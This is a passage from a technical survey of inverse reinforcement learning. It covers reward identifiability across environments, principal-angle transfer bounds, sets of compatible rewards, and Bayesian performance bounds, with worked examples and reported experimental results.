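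Two discount factors can replace two sets of dynamics. If both experts face the same transition matrices $P_a$, the equation becomes $W_1 - W_2 = P_a(\gamma_1 W_1 - \gamma_2 W_2)$ for every action. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so $(P_a - P_b)(\gamma_1 W_1 - \gamma_2 W_2) = 0$ for any two actions. If only constant functions satisfy these equations, then $\gamma_1 W_1 - \gamma_2 W_2$ is constant. $W_1 - W_2$ equals the same constant, and since $\gamma_1 \neq \gamma_2$, both functions must be constant. The previous section compared actions in the same way to identify a state-only reward from a single expert. Here the researcher has to know both discount factors, and Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong one can badly distort the recovered reward.

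The rank condition is often easy to meet. In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states, Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 every time. On a 10 by 10 grid, they met the condition by changing the amount of randomness in the agent's moves, or by changing only the discount factor.

### When no number of environments is enough

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward up to a constant if any part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the agent and of everything else. A bonus for sunny days raises the value of every policy by the same amount, so it never affects anyone's behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless in any target environment where the agent still can't control the weather.

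Every reward that fits the observed experts gives an optimal policy in a particular new environment exactly when demonstrations from that environment wouldn't shrink the set of compatible rewards any further. Checking this condition is another rank calculation.

Rolland and colleagues ran a test on a grid where a randomly changing wind pushes the agent. Each expert faced a different distribution of wind directions. Identification improved with each of the first four experts, but adding more didn't improve it further. Rewards that fitted those four also produced optimal policies under new wind distributions. Rolland and colleagues suspect that the number of experts needed is related to the number of possible wind directions. In a model of a firm whose productivity fluctuates on its own, two experts gave a rank of 552, far below the 799 that identification requires. Rewards that fitted both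 experts still transferred to a market with much larger fluctuations.

### Why a rank condition fails with estimated policies

These results assume exact knowledge of the experts' policies. A rank is a whole number, so it doesn't distinguish a barely adequate pair of environments from a good one. Suppose $\beta = 0.01$ in the two-button example. An expert at temperature 1 then presses a in the cold state 49.8% of the time. If the reward were reversed, with −1 for each warm step, it would press a 50.2% of the time. An algorithm would need to observe about 50,000 choices in the cold state for this gap to exceed two standard errors.

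With less data, it could easily return the reversed reward, which fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show what happens when an agent uses this reward in a target where pressing a in the cold state keeps the agent cold, b leads to warmth, and the warm state is permanent. The agent stays cold with a probability of about 96% at each step. Averaged over the two starting states, it loses 4.81 of the roughly 16 it could have obtained, with the entropy bonus included. (The formula printed for this target names the warm state where it should name the cold one. Taken literally, it would give a loss of about 1.1, while the version described here reproduces the reported 4.81.)

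Rolland and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated dynamics by requiring the matrix's second-smallest singular value to exceed a margin. But the example has no error in the dynamics and fails because of small errors in the estimated policies.

### Principal angles between environments

The reward changes that leave behaviour in an environment unchanged form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards, which is that environment's *unidentifiable subspace*. If two of these subspaces are nearly parallel, the second expert adds little information. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two planes to more dimensions. For subspaces $\mathcal{V}$ and $\mathcal{W}$, the $i$-th angle is given by

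$$\cos\theta_i = \max_{v \in \mathcal{V},\; w \in \mathcal{W}} \langle v, w\rangle,$$

where $v$ and $w$ have length one and are perpendicular to the directions already chosen for the earlier angles. The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward is unidentifiable in both environments. The second is zero only if the subspaces share another direction, in which case the rank condition fails.

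Their theorem for two experts assumes that each loses at most $\hat\varepsilon$ compared with the best policy for the recovered reward. The loss in any target is then at most

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{C \sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $C$ depends on the environments, the possible rewards and the form of the entropy bonus. The data from each expert confine the reward to a band around one of the subspaces, shifted to pass through the true reward. Two bands that cross at a wide angle have a small overlap. If they are almost parallel, the overlap is long and can contain rewards that are very different from the true one.

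In the two-button example, the second angle is about 0.4 degrees at $\beta = 0.01$ and 36 degrees at $\beta = 0.75$, the largest possible value. If $C$ were the same for both, the bound would be about 9,000 times larger at the smaller angle.

The bound is too loose to predict actual scores. With the usual entropy bonus, a discount factor of 0.9, temperature 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound contains a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Angles are more useful for comparing pairs of environments. On a windy grid, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned rewards from one expert with a north wind and one with an east wind. Stronger winds increased the second angle, and the rewards then transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid where the actions had swapped directions.

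If there is only one source, the relevant angle is the *largest* one between source and target, and it should be small. The bound then contains a term proportional to $\sin^2\theta_{\max}$, which doesn't shrink with more data. Suppose an algorithm sees only the first environment of the example and happens to return the reversed reward:

| Target | Largest angle from the source | Loss in the target |
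|---|---|---|
| The source itself | 0° | 0 |
| Second environment, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.4° | 0.0001 |
| Second environment, $\beta = 0.5$ | 22° | 0.64 |
| Target with a permanent warm state | 49° | 4.81 |

The recovered reward is equally wrong in every row.

### Worst-case suboptimality and the part that data can't remove

Villin and colleagues study which environments to observe when demonstrations are expensive but changing the environment is cheap. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction, but each demonstration takes the time of a skilled operator. Their score for a recovered reward $\hat r$ is its *worst-case suboptimality* over a set of dynamics $\mathcal{P}$:

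$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \left( V_{r,P}^{*} - V_{r,P}^{\pi_{\hat r,P}} \right).$$

In each environment, the agent follows the entropy-regularised policy for the recovered reward. The evaluator computes that policy's loss under the true reward, including the entropy bonus, and reports the largest loss across the environments. A reward that works in 99 environments but fails badly in one gets a bad score, even though its average loss would be low.

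Each environment also has an *identifiable subspace*, which contains the directions perpendicular to its unidentifiable ones. In the example with two buttons, the reward has four numbers. The first environment identifies two dimensions, the difference between the buttons in each state. Adding the second environment raises the total to three, leaving only the constant unidentified.

Their algorithm first takes the environments in turn as a warm-up. It then repeatedly picks the environment with the largest estimated *information gain*. Information gain compares how much a demonstration in that environment would reveal in each direction of reward space with how much earlier demonstrations have revealed. The gain is low when a demonstration would mostly repeat known information.

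After $n$ rounds with $m$ trajectories each, the loss in any target $P$, including one outside the training set, is

$$\tilde{\mathcal{O}}\left(\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{nm}\right) + \mathcal{O}\left(g_\perp(P)\, B^2\right),$$

provided that the warm-up takes at most half the rounds and $m$ isn't too large. Here $d_U$ is the number of dimensions that the training environments identify together, $d_\star$ adjusts this for noise in the demonstrations, and $B$ limits the size of the true reward.

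Apart from logarithmic factors, the first term halves when the number of demonstrations doubles. The second term is a bias that doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. The quantity $g_\perp(P)$ measures how strongly the best policy in the target responds to reward changes that no training environment can reveal. Only a different set of training environments can reduce it. The bias is at most proportional to the squared sine of the largest angle between what the target identifies and what the training environments together identify. It disappears if the training environments identify everything that matters in the target.

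Even a tiny positive $\beta$ removes the bias. This is consistent with the failure at $\beta = 0.01$ because the warm-up still has to collect enough information in every identifiable direction. In the example, the information about the expert's preference for warmth is proportional to $\beta^2$, so reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the bound on the warm-up's length about 100 times larger.

### Transfer to 1,000 unseen environments

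To test the algorithm, Villin and colleagues built sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. In some sets, an evolutionary search made the environments about equally different from one another ("uniformly diverse"). In others, some environments were much more isolated than the rest ("arbitrarily diverse"). Each method received 100 expert trajectories from a set, and the researchers then scored it on 1,000 unseen environments. They repeated this with 20 random seeds. The table gives the worst-case loss, multiplied by 100:

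| Method | Uniformly diverse training set | Arbitrarily diverse training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 ± 0.02 | 12.63 ± 0.14 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 ± 0.02 | 13.63 ± 0.15 |
| Environment design, an earlier active method | 3.32 ± 0.02 | 16.52 ± 0.22 |
| Environments in turn | 3.15 ± 0.02 | 19.59 ± 0.19 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 ± 0.16 | 24.36 ± 0.09 |
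| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 ± 0.37 | 96.06 ± 0.42 |
| Copied policy from one environment | 15.05 ± 0.18 | 20.01 ± 0.10 |
| RIME, one policy trained for many environments | 4.91 ± 0.03 | 24.47 ± 0.34 |

With uniformly diverse sets, the number of environments matters much more than how the algorithm chooses among them. IRL in a single environment has about six times the loss of any method that uses all ten. Active choice makes a larger difference with arbitrarily diverse sets, where it reduces the loss by about a third compared with taking the environments in turn. The warm-up that the theory requires makes the results slightly worse in both columns.

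In both columns, the copied policy does better than IRL in a single environment. With arbitrarily diverse sets, even IRL with the environments in turn is barely ahead of the copied policy. Copying probably works well because every action in every state has its own random reward, so how good an action is depends largely on its immediate reward, which is the same under all dynamics. The table doesn't include a random policy for comparison.

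Angles alone don't explain the difference between the columns. The search aimed for a second angle of 45 degrees in the uniformly diverse sets, but the average was only about 2 degrees, compared with 33 degrees in the arbitrarily diverse sets. Every method did worse with the arbitrarily diverse sets, although the theorem for two experts might suggest that they would give better transfer. The theorem gives only an upper bound, which also depends on how often the expert visits its rarest state, and pairwise angles don't measure what ten environments identify together. The individual environments in the arbitrarily diverse sets may be less informative, since methods given only one environment also did worse with them.

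### Mazes without a solution

The second experiment of Villin and colleagues uses sets of 100 mazes on a 7 by 7 grid. The mazes in a set differ only in their walls, and the agent gets a reward for waiting in any of three goal cells. The researchers track the worst-case loss over the 100 mazes and the *reward error*, which is the Euclidean distance between the recovered and true rewards after shifting one of them by the constant that minimizes this distance.

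Actively choosing mazes from the start took 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case loss that taking the mazes in turn reached after 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. Active choice also had lower reward error, and both results held for sets of 5 and 20 mazes.

Tracking both measures is useful because either can be misleading on its own. In the example with two buttons at $\beta = 0.01$, the reversed reward has a worst-case loss of only 0.0001 over the two source environments. But its reward error is 2, twice that of a constant reward, which suggests it may fail in other environments. Errors in cells that the agent can't reach in any maze increase the reward error but not the worst-case loss.

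About a third of the mazes in each set have no path to any goal, and the active rule often chose these. In a solvable maze, the expert heads for a goal and rarely visits cells elsewhere. If the goals are out of reach but the rest of the maze is open, the expert wanders and chooses all actions equally often, which shows that no reachable cell is better than the others. The experts in these tests have a temperature of 0.05, so an extra reward of 0.05 for one action, with all else equal, would make them choose it about 2.7 times as often as each alternative. Equally frequent actions therefore rule out even small rewards in the cells the expert can reach.

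An unsolvable maze is informative only because the algorithm assumes an entropy-regularised expert. For an optimal expert, every action in such a maze would be equally good. A person might search for a hidden exit or give up. The guarantees that Villin and colleagues give for imperfect experts hold only if a single reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in all the environments. Someone who searches hard in a solvable maze and gives up in an unsolvable one may not meet this condition. All the experts in the study are simulated, and the environments are small enough to solve exactly.

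### Reporting how far apart source and target are

The same reversed reward can lose anything from 0 to 4.81 depending on the target, so a paper that reports transfer should also report how different its source and target are. For environments with a finite table of states, one matrix calculation, a singular value decomposition, gives all the principal angles that measure this difference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the calculation also works with estimated dynamics, because the error in the sine of each angle is at most proportional to the error in the dynamics.

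Papers that report the angles should also describe the data, because the angles don't show which states and actions the expert visited. Hao and colleagues, who study transfer from one source to one given target, require the source data to cover the states and actions that the best policy in the target visits. Even when the angle between the two environments is small, the data can fail this condition if the expert rarely visits those states and actions in the source.

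This calculation isn't available for simulated robots with continuous states. Researchers can instead grade their targets by the size of the change, such as shortening a leg by 10% or 20%. If there are several sources, researchers should compare the target with all of them together, because a target can be far from each source separately and still depend only on parts of the reward that the sources jointly identify.

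## Scoring the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations

An algorithm that returns one reward has to pick it from the many that fit the demonstrations, so its score depends partly on luck. An algorithm can instead return the whole set of compatible rewards and be judged on how accurate that set is. Metelli and others proposed this in 2021, and Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to measure the error. They acknowledge that this only postpones the choice, because anyone who wants to act on the set still needs a rule for doing so.

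### The distance between two sets of rewards

The algorithm has to estimate the compatible set from samples of the dynamics and of the expert's choices. To compare the estimated set $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ with the true set $\mathcal{R}$, Metelli and colleagues use the *Hausdorff distance*:

$$\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{R}, \hat{\mathcal{R}}) = \max\left\{ \sup_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \inf_{\hat r \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}} d(r, \hat r),\; \sup_{\hat r \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}} \inf_{r \in \mathcal{R}} d(r, \hat r) \right\}.$$

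The Hausdorff distance between the two sets is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. The distance $d$ between two rewards is their largest difference at any state, action and time step. All rewards lie between −1 and 1.

Suppose an optimal expert has a single choice between buttons L and R and always presses L. The compatible set contains every reward that gives L at least as much as R.

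| Set that the algorithm returns | Largest gap from a returned reward to a compatible one | Largest gap from a compatible reward to a returned one | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L at least as good as R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the zero reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Every reward between −1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L and R equally good | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both directions are necessary because, with only one, an algorithm could get a perfect score by returning just the zero reward or by returning every reward. The last row shows what an algorithm that assumes an optimal expert would return if the expert had pressed R once by accident.

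Metelli and colleagues prove that small errors in the estimates lead to small errors in the set:

$$\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{R}, \hat{\mathcal{R}}) \le \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

$\rho$ is the largest value across all states, actions and steps. Each value is the error in the transition probabilities, plus 1 if the algorithm is wrong about whether the expert ever takes that action, with the total multiplied by the number of steps left. The expert's exact action probabilities don't matter, because an optimal expert takes only optimal actions.

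The bound is informative only if $\rho < 1$. The zero reward belongs to every compatible set and is within 1 of every allowed reward, so the distance between two compatible sets can never exceed 1. A single mistake about whether the expert ever takes an action makes the bound uninformative. So does a total error of 0.1 in the transition probabilities of one action when ten steps are left.

With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, any algorithm that estimates the set to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ needs a number of samples of order at least

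$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right).$$

Metelli and colleagues show that sampling every state and action equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) describes state-action pairs by known features, so the statistical error at a pair depends on the number of features and how well the data cover that pair's features, rather than on the number of states.

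Restricting the form of the reward can make the set harder to estimate. Suppose that button a leads to a good state 51% of the time and otherwise to a bad one, and button b leads to each half the time. An expert who presses a is consistent with a state-only reward of 1 for the good state and −1 for the bad one. If the algorithm estimates 49% instead of 51%, the estimated set contains only state-only rewards that give the bad state at least as much reward as the good one. The nearest of these gives both states 0, which differs from the original reward by 1 in each state. If the reward can also depend on the action, adding 0.01 for a and subtracting 0.01 for b is enough to make the original reward fit the estimated dynamics.

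Metelli and colleagues give a similar counterexample for state-only rewards, which is awkward because Fu and colleagues relied on those rewards for transfer. They also give counterexamples for rewards that stay the same over time and for rewards that separate the best action from the rest by a margin.

### Measuring differences in value

A maximum over all states suits an algorithm with a simulator that can be started in any state, but it is too strict for one that learns from recorded trajectories. If no policy can reach a state, the recordings contain no information about what actions do there. The score then stays poor no matter how many trajectories are recorded, even though that state affects no policy's return.

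Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore compare the values that two rewards give to a policy, averaged over the states the policy visits:

$$d^\pi(r, \hat r) = \max_h\, \mathbb{E}_{s_h \sim \pi}\left| V_h^\pi(s_h; r) - V_h^\pi(s_h; \hat r) \right|,$$

where $V_h^\pi(s; r)$ is the expected reward from step $h$ onwards. The weak form of the metric uses one chosen policy, and the strong form, $d^{\mathrm{all}}$, takes the largest distance over all policies.

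In the earlier example with two rooms, the expert walks from A to B and stays there. Suppose a recovered reward is correct except that it gives 100 for staying in A instead of 1. All values on the expert's path are correct, so the weak distance for the expert's policy is zero, but a planner using this reward would stay in A. The strong distance is at least 990 (at $\gamma = 0.9$) because it also covers the policy of staying in A. If the reward for staying in A were −100 instead, the strong distance would rise to at least 1,010, but a planner would still walk to B and lose nothing.

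Zhao and colleagues extend the metric from single rewards to sets by labeling each compatible reward with two functions. The first, $V$, gives the value of each state. The second gives how far each action the expert never takes falls short of that value. A label produces a compatible reward under the true dynamics and an estimate of that reward under estimated dynamics. The distance between the sets is the largest $d^\pi$ between two rewards with the same label. It is never smaller than the Hausdorff distance based on $d^\pi$, because the Hausdorff distance can pair each reward with the nearest reward in the other set.

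Even the weak form guarantees good planning if the estimated reward is never higher than the true one. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under $r$ and $\hat\pi$ the best under $\hat r$, and suppose $d^{\pi^*}(r, \hat r) \le \epsilon$. Then

$$V_r^{\pi^*} \le V_{\hat r}^{\pi^*} + \epsilon \le V_{\hat r}^{\hat\pi} + \epsilon \le V_r^{\hat\pi} + \epsilon.$$

The first step uses the small distance, the second uses the fact that $\hat\pi$ is best under $\hat r$, and the third uses $\hat r \le r$. So $\hat\pi$ loses at most $\epsilon$. The reward with 100 for staying in A violates $\hat r \le r$, while the one with −100 satisfies it.

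### Learning the set from recorded data

With recorded data, Zhao and colleagues meet this condition through *pessimism*. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty from each estimated reward, with larger penalties for state-action pairs that have fewer observations. It needs a number of recorded runs proportional to $C^\star/\epsilon^2$, where $C^\star$ is an average, over state-action pairs, of how often the evaluated policy visits a pair divided by how often the data-collecting policy does. If the evaluated policy visits a pair that the data-collecting policy never visits, $C^\star$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

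If the recordings come from the expert and the evaluated policy is also the expert's, $C^\star$ is at most 1, so ordinary demonstrations are enough for the weak form. The strong form requires the algorithm to explore the environment itself and receive the expert's feedback as it explores.

Pessimistic methods deliberately lower rewards where data are scarce, which makes those rewards inaccurate. The penalty for an unvisited state-action pair can be on the order of the number of steps in a run, while the true rewards there may lie between −1 and 1. This keeps a planner close to the data, which is safe in the source environment, but the rewards outside the data reflect missing data more than the expert's preferences.

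The planning guarantee also applies to each label separately. Nobody knows which label belongs to the true reward, so even a perfectly estimated set does not determine which policy to use.

### Preparing for the worst reward in the set

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the output whose worst loss over the compatible set is smallest:

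$$\min_{x} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r, x).$$

Here $x$ is whatever the application needs, and $L(r, x)$ is the loss from using $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. If $x$ is a policy for a new environment, $L$ is its regret there. Lazzati and Metelli call the minimised worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the application. Researchers can compute it without knowing anything about the true reward beyond the compatible set, so they can use it for human demonstrators too, unlike a score against the true reward.

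The earlier example with swapped wires shows how the rule works. Suppose only two rewards are possible, the one that favours state A and the shaped one that favours pressing button a. In the target, where a now leads to B, always pressing a loses 100 under the first reward and nothing under the second. Always pressing b loses nothing under the first and 100 under the second. Choosing by coin toss loses 50 on average under either, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss. The uninformativeness is therefore 50, which means the demonstrations don't settle what to do in the target.

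Planning by this rule is often impractical. The full set of compatible rewards is unbounded, so every policy's worst-case loss would be infinite without a limit on the rewards. Even with a limit, the optimisation is hard in general. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves a simpler problem by estimating how much more value one given policy has than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences that compatible rewards allow and returns their midpoint, so the worst possible error is half the gap between those two differences.

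Rob-ReL was tested on a simulated road with three lanes, where an invented person, Alice, values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. It had to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the correct answer was 0.39. It received one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three comparisons between trajectories. The rewards compatible with this feedback allowed any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82.

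An arbitrary compatible reward could have been off by as much as 1.64. The interval includes zero, so the feedback didn't determine which policy Alice prefers. The experiment used exact policies and dynamics and had only three unknown numbers, so it illustrates the rule but doesn't show how wide the intervals would be in a realistic task.

Some older methods follow the same rule without computing a set. Abbeel and Ng's method of matching the expert's features, for example, protects the learner against every possible weight vector. If the output has to be a reward, the rule selects the *Chebyshev centre* of the compatible set, which is the reward whose distance to the farthest member is smallest. This reward may lie outside the set, in which case it doesn't explain the demonstrations.

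### Averaging over the set

A less cautious rule minimises the average loss over the compatible rewards, which requires deciding how much weight each of them gets. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that this reduces to ordinary planning. With weights $w(r)$, the average loss of a policy $\pi$ in a target environment with dynamics $P'$ is

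$$\int_{\mathcal{R}} w(r)\left(V_{r,P'}^* - V_{r,P'}^\pi\right) dr.$$

The policy doesn't affect the first term. The second term is linear in the reward, so minimising the average loss means maximising value under the average reward, or *centroid*.

A common choice of weights treats every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but this prior makes some expert policies more likely than others before any demonstrations are observed. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The first ends the run, and the second leads to a room with two exits. If the four rewards for the doors and exits are independent and uniform, the second door is best about 64% of the time, because the agent can take the better of the two exits.

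Lazzati and Metelli remove the bias by limiting the value and advantage functions instead of the reward itself, so that every policy gets the same total weight in the source environment. The centroids then have simple formulas:

| Model of the expert | Average compatible reward, after rescaling |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the expert's action in each visited state, 0 for any other action there |
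| Entropy-regularised | $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ |
| Boltzmann-rational | $\log \pi_E(a \mid s) - \log \max_{a'} \pi_E(a' \mid s)$ |

The softmax formulas assume that the expert reaches every state. For an optimal expert, the algorithm that estimates the centroid gives every action in an unvisited state the same intermediate reward.

The first of these rewards resembles the pathological family that Cao and colleagues described, and the second is the reward that Fu and colleagues called entangled. Averaging removes everything that the behaviour doesn't determine, so the centroid reflects only the behaviour. If the model of the expert is right, planning with the centroid is optimal in the source environment. But in the example with swapped wires, the centroid favours pressing a, so planning with it does no better than a copied policy.

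Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations on 10 by 10 grids and reversed the effect of all four arrow actions in the target. In one case, the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. They compared the centroid's policy with one that matches, as closely as the new dynamics allow, how often the expert took each action in each state. The two policies were quite similar and tended to replay the expert's actions. The main difference was that the centroid weights all visited states equally, while the matching policy gives more weight to those the expert visited often.

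This comparison shows how the centroid generalises behaviour, but not how well that behaviour does under a true reward, because it measured similarity to the expert instead of regret. The method's clearest advantage is that it needs few demonstrations. If the expert is optimal and follows a deterministic policy, the demonstrations only have to include each state on the expert's route once. For an expert that visits 50 states, each in at least 10% of runs, about 70 demonstrations are enough to guarantee a 95% probability of finding the centroid exactly, provided the runs are long enough.

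### A bound on value loss from posterior samples

Bayesian IRL replaces the set with a distribution. It starts with a prior over rewards and updates it according to how probable each reward makes the demonstrations, which gives the *posterior*. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) use the posterior to bound the value that any given policy loses. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Since the size of the loss depends on the reward's scale, they fix the scale by requiring the weights' absolute values to add to 1.

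Their method has four steps. The numbers are the settings from their grid experiments, with 95% for both the share of the posterior that the bound covers and the confidence in the bound.

1. *Sample rewards from the posterior.* The likelihood of the demonstrations $D$ comes from a Boltzmann-rational expert:

$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{\exp\left(c\,Q_R^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(c\,Q_R^*(s,b)\right)}.$$

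The constant $c$ sets how much to trust the expert. A random walk through the possible weights visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Brown and Niekum took 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th, which left 495 rewards.

2. *Compute the loss under each sample.* For each reward $R_i$, solve for the best policy and subtract the value of the policy under evaluation: $Z_i = V_{R_i}^* - V_{R_i}^{\pi}$. This is the policy's regret if $R_i$ is the true reward.

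3. *Sort the 495 losses* from smallest to largest.

4. *Read off the bound.* The 95% point of the sorted list is near position 471, but the sample may be unrepresentative. Brown and Niekum move further up, to position

$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rceil,$$

where $N$ is the number of samples, $\alpha$ is the share of the posterior to cover, and $z_{1-\delta}$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Here $k = 478$, and the 478th loss is the bound.

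To cover 99% of the posterior, $k$ rises to 494, so the bound is the second-largest loss. With only 100 samples, the formula would give position 101, which doesn't exist. The formula also assumes independent samples, which is why Brown and Niekum kept only every 20th step.

In finance, the 95% point of a distribution of losses is called the *value at risk*. It doesn't depend on how large the worst 5% of losses are. Brown and Niekum note that other measures of risk would also work in their method.

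### How tight the bound is

Brown and Niekum tested the bound in 200 random grid worlds of 9 by 9 cells with eight kinds of terrain. For one comparison, they evaluated policies from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and included a general bound that Syed and Schapire had proved in 2008. The table shows the average amount by which each bound exceeded the true loss:

| Demonstrations | Posterior bound, 95% | Posterior bound, 99% | Syed and Schapire |
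|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 47.53 |

The older bound is vacuous in all three rows because it exceeds the largest possible loss. The weights limit the difference between any two terrains to 1 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 and the same starting cell, no policy can lose more than 9. If the older bound kept shrinking at the rate in the table, it would need about 250 demonstrations to fall below 9, and 23,146 to match the value the posterior bound reaches with one. However, the older bound requires no prior and no softmax model.

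The 95% posterior bound was at or above the true loss in 98% of trials, and the 99% bound in all of them. The bounds were well calibrated, but the test favoured them because the researchers drew the true weights at random from the range over which the prior was uniform.

A driving task compares the posterior bound with a simple worst-case bound. The latter measures how much each feature's average total differs between the demonstration and the policy, and assumes that all the reward depends on the feature with the largest difference. Brown and Niekum supplied one demonstration of 100 steps that avoided collisions, and evaluated three policies:

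| Policy | Collisions | Posterior bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The posterior bound ranks the policies correctly. The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because its lane use differs most from the demonstration, and lane features are active more often than the collision feature. The worst-case bound does not account for the demonstrator's random lane changes, which make a strong lane preference unlikely.

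The posterior can also guide the choice of policy. In a small grid, one demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones, but not by how much. The policy for the most probable reward treated red as only slightly worse. Brown and Niekum changed that policy one state at a time, always making the change that most reduced the 99% bound. The final policy avoids red.

### Asking for demonstrations until the guarantee holds

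If the bound is too high, one can ask for more demonstrations. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which ones to request. They seek a policy that is *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that its regret is at most $\epsilon$ with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. This criterion is closely related to Brown and Niekum's bound. If a policy's loss is at most 0.94 with posterior probability at least 95%, the policy meets the criterion with $\epsilon = 0.94$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

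Metelli and colleagues use the same phrase differently, as do Zhao and colleagues. They treat the true reward as fixed, and their probability concerns which data the algorithm happens to receive. The probability here concerns which reward produced a fixed set of data, so it depends on the prior.

In each round, the algorithm of Bajgar and colleagues chooses a starting state and the expert supplies a trajectory from there. The choice is based on the *immediate regret* in each state, which is the value lost by taking the policy's action once and acting optimally afterwards. If this is below $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ everywhere, the discounted losses of a whole run add up to less than $\epsilon$. The algorithm sorts each alternative action into one of three classes by how much value the policy loses by not taking it: none, less than this threshold, or more. It then chooses the starting state whose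 trajectory is expected to be most informative about these classes.

An earlier method by Kweon and others starts trajectories where the expert's predicted actions are most uncertain, which can fail completely. One grid used by Bajgar and colleagues contains a "jail" that the agent can never leave. All actions there are equally good, so a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses among them at random. The earlier method therefore keeps requesting demonstrations from the jail and learns nothing.

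Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations, which they describe as the first such guarantee for active IRL with imperfect experts. The requirement in each state can still be hard to meet. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is 0.01, and an expert at temperature 1 barely favours the better of two actions whose values differ by that amount, as in the earlier example with L and R. Distinguishing this preference from chance by two standard errors takes about 160,000 observed choices in that state. The requirement is also stricter than necessary for average performance, because it applies equally to rarely visited states.

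### When posterior bounds are wrong or uninformative

Both posterior methods assume a Boltzmann-rational expert whose degree of randomness is known. It is set by $c$, with higher values meaning less randomness. Brown and Niekum tested what happens when the assumed value is wrong, using demonstrators who took a random action 20% of the time. For $1 < c \le 10$, the bounds were highly accurate and tighter than the worst-case bound. With $c = 50$, the method treated the mistakes as deliberate, and its bounds were often below the true loss. With $c = 0$, it treats every demonstration as random, so the posterior equals the prior and the bound does not depend on the demonstrations.

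More data doesn't correct a wrong model of the expert. In the earlier example with buttons A and B, if a method wrongly assumes that the entropy-regularised expert is Boltzmann-rational, more demonstrations increase its confidence that B is the better button. Its bound on the loss from always pressing B approaches zero, while the true loss stays at 1.

The prior matters most where the demonstrations can't distinguish between rewards. An evaluator can compute the same bound for a new environment by calculating each sample's loss there. In the example with swapped wires, suppose the prior splits its weight equally between the two rewards. They explain the source behaviour equally well, so the posterior stays at 50% each. The 95% bound for always pressing a in the target is then 100, the largest possible loss, however many source demonstrations the expert gives. If the prior instead gives 97%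 to the shaped reward, the 95% point of the losses is zero, although the true loss is 100.

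## Why the criteria disagree on the same reward

The same recovered reward can get a nearly perfect score by one criterion and the worst possible score by another. The earlier environment with six numbers shows how. After two forced steps, the agent presses L, which leads to state $x$, or R, which leads to state $y$. The true reward is 10 for the first forced step, −10 for the second, 1 for leaving $x$, and 0 for pressing L, pressing R or leaving $y$. In the target environment, L leads to $y$ and R leads to $x$.

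### Four rewards and three scores

The table lists the six entries in the same order. The correlation is Pearson's, with equal weight on each entry. The agents plan perfectly. The best true return is 1 and the worst is 0, so regret is at most 1.

| Recovered reward | Entries | Correlation with the true reward | Expected value difference in the source | Transfer regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the true reward plus 3 | 23, −17, 3, 3, 5, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
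| Shaped reward | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Misplaced reward | 10, −10, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |
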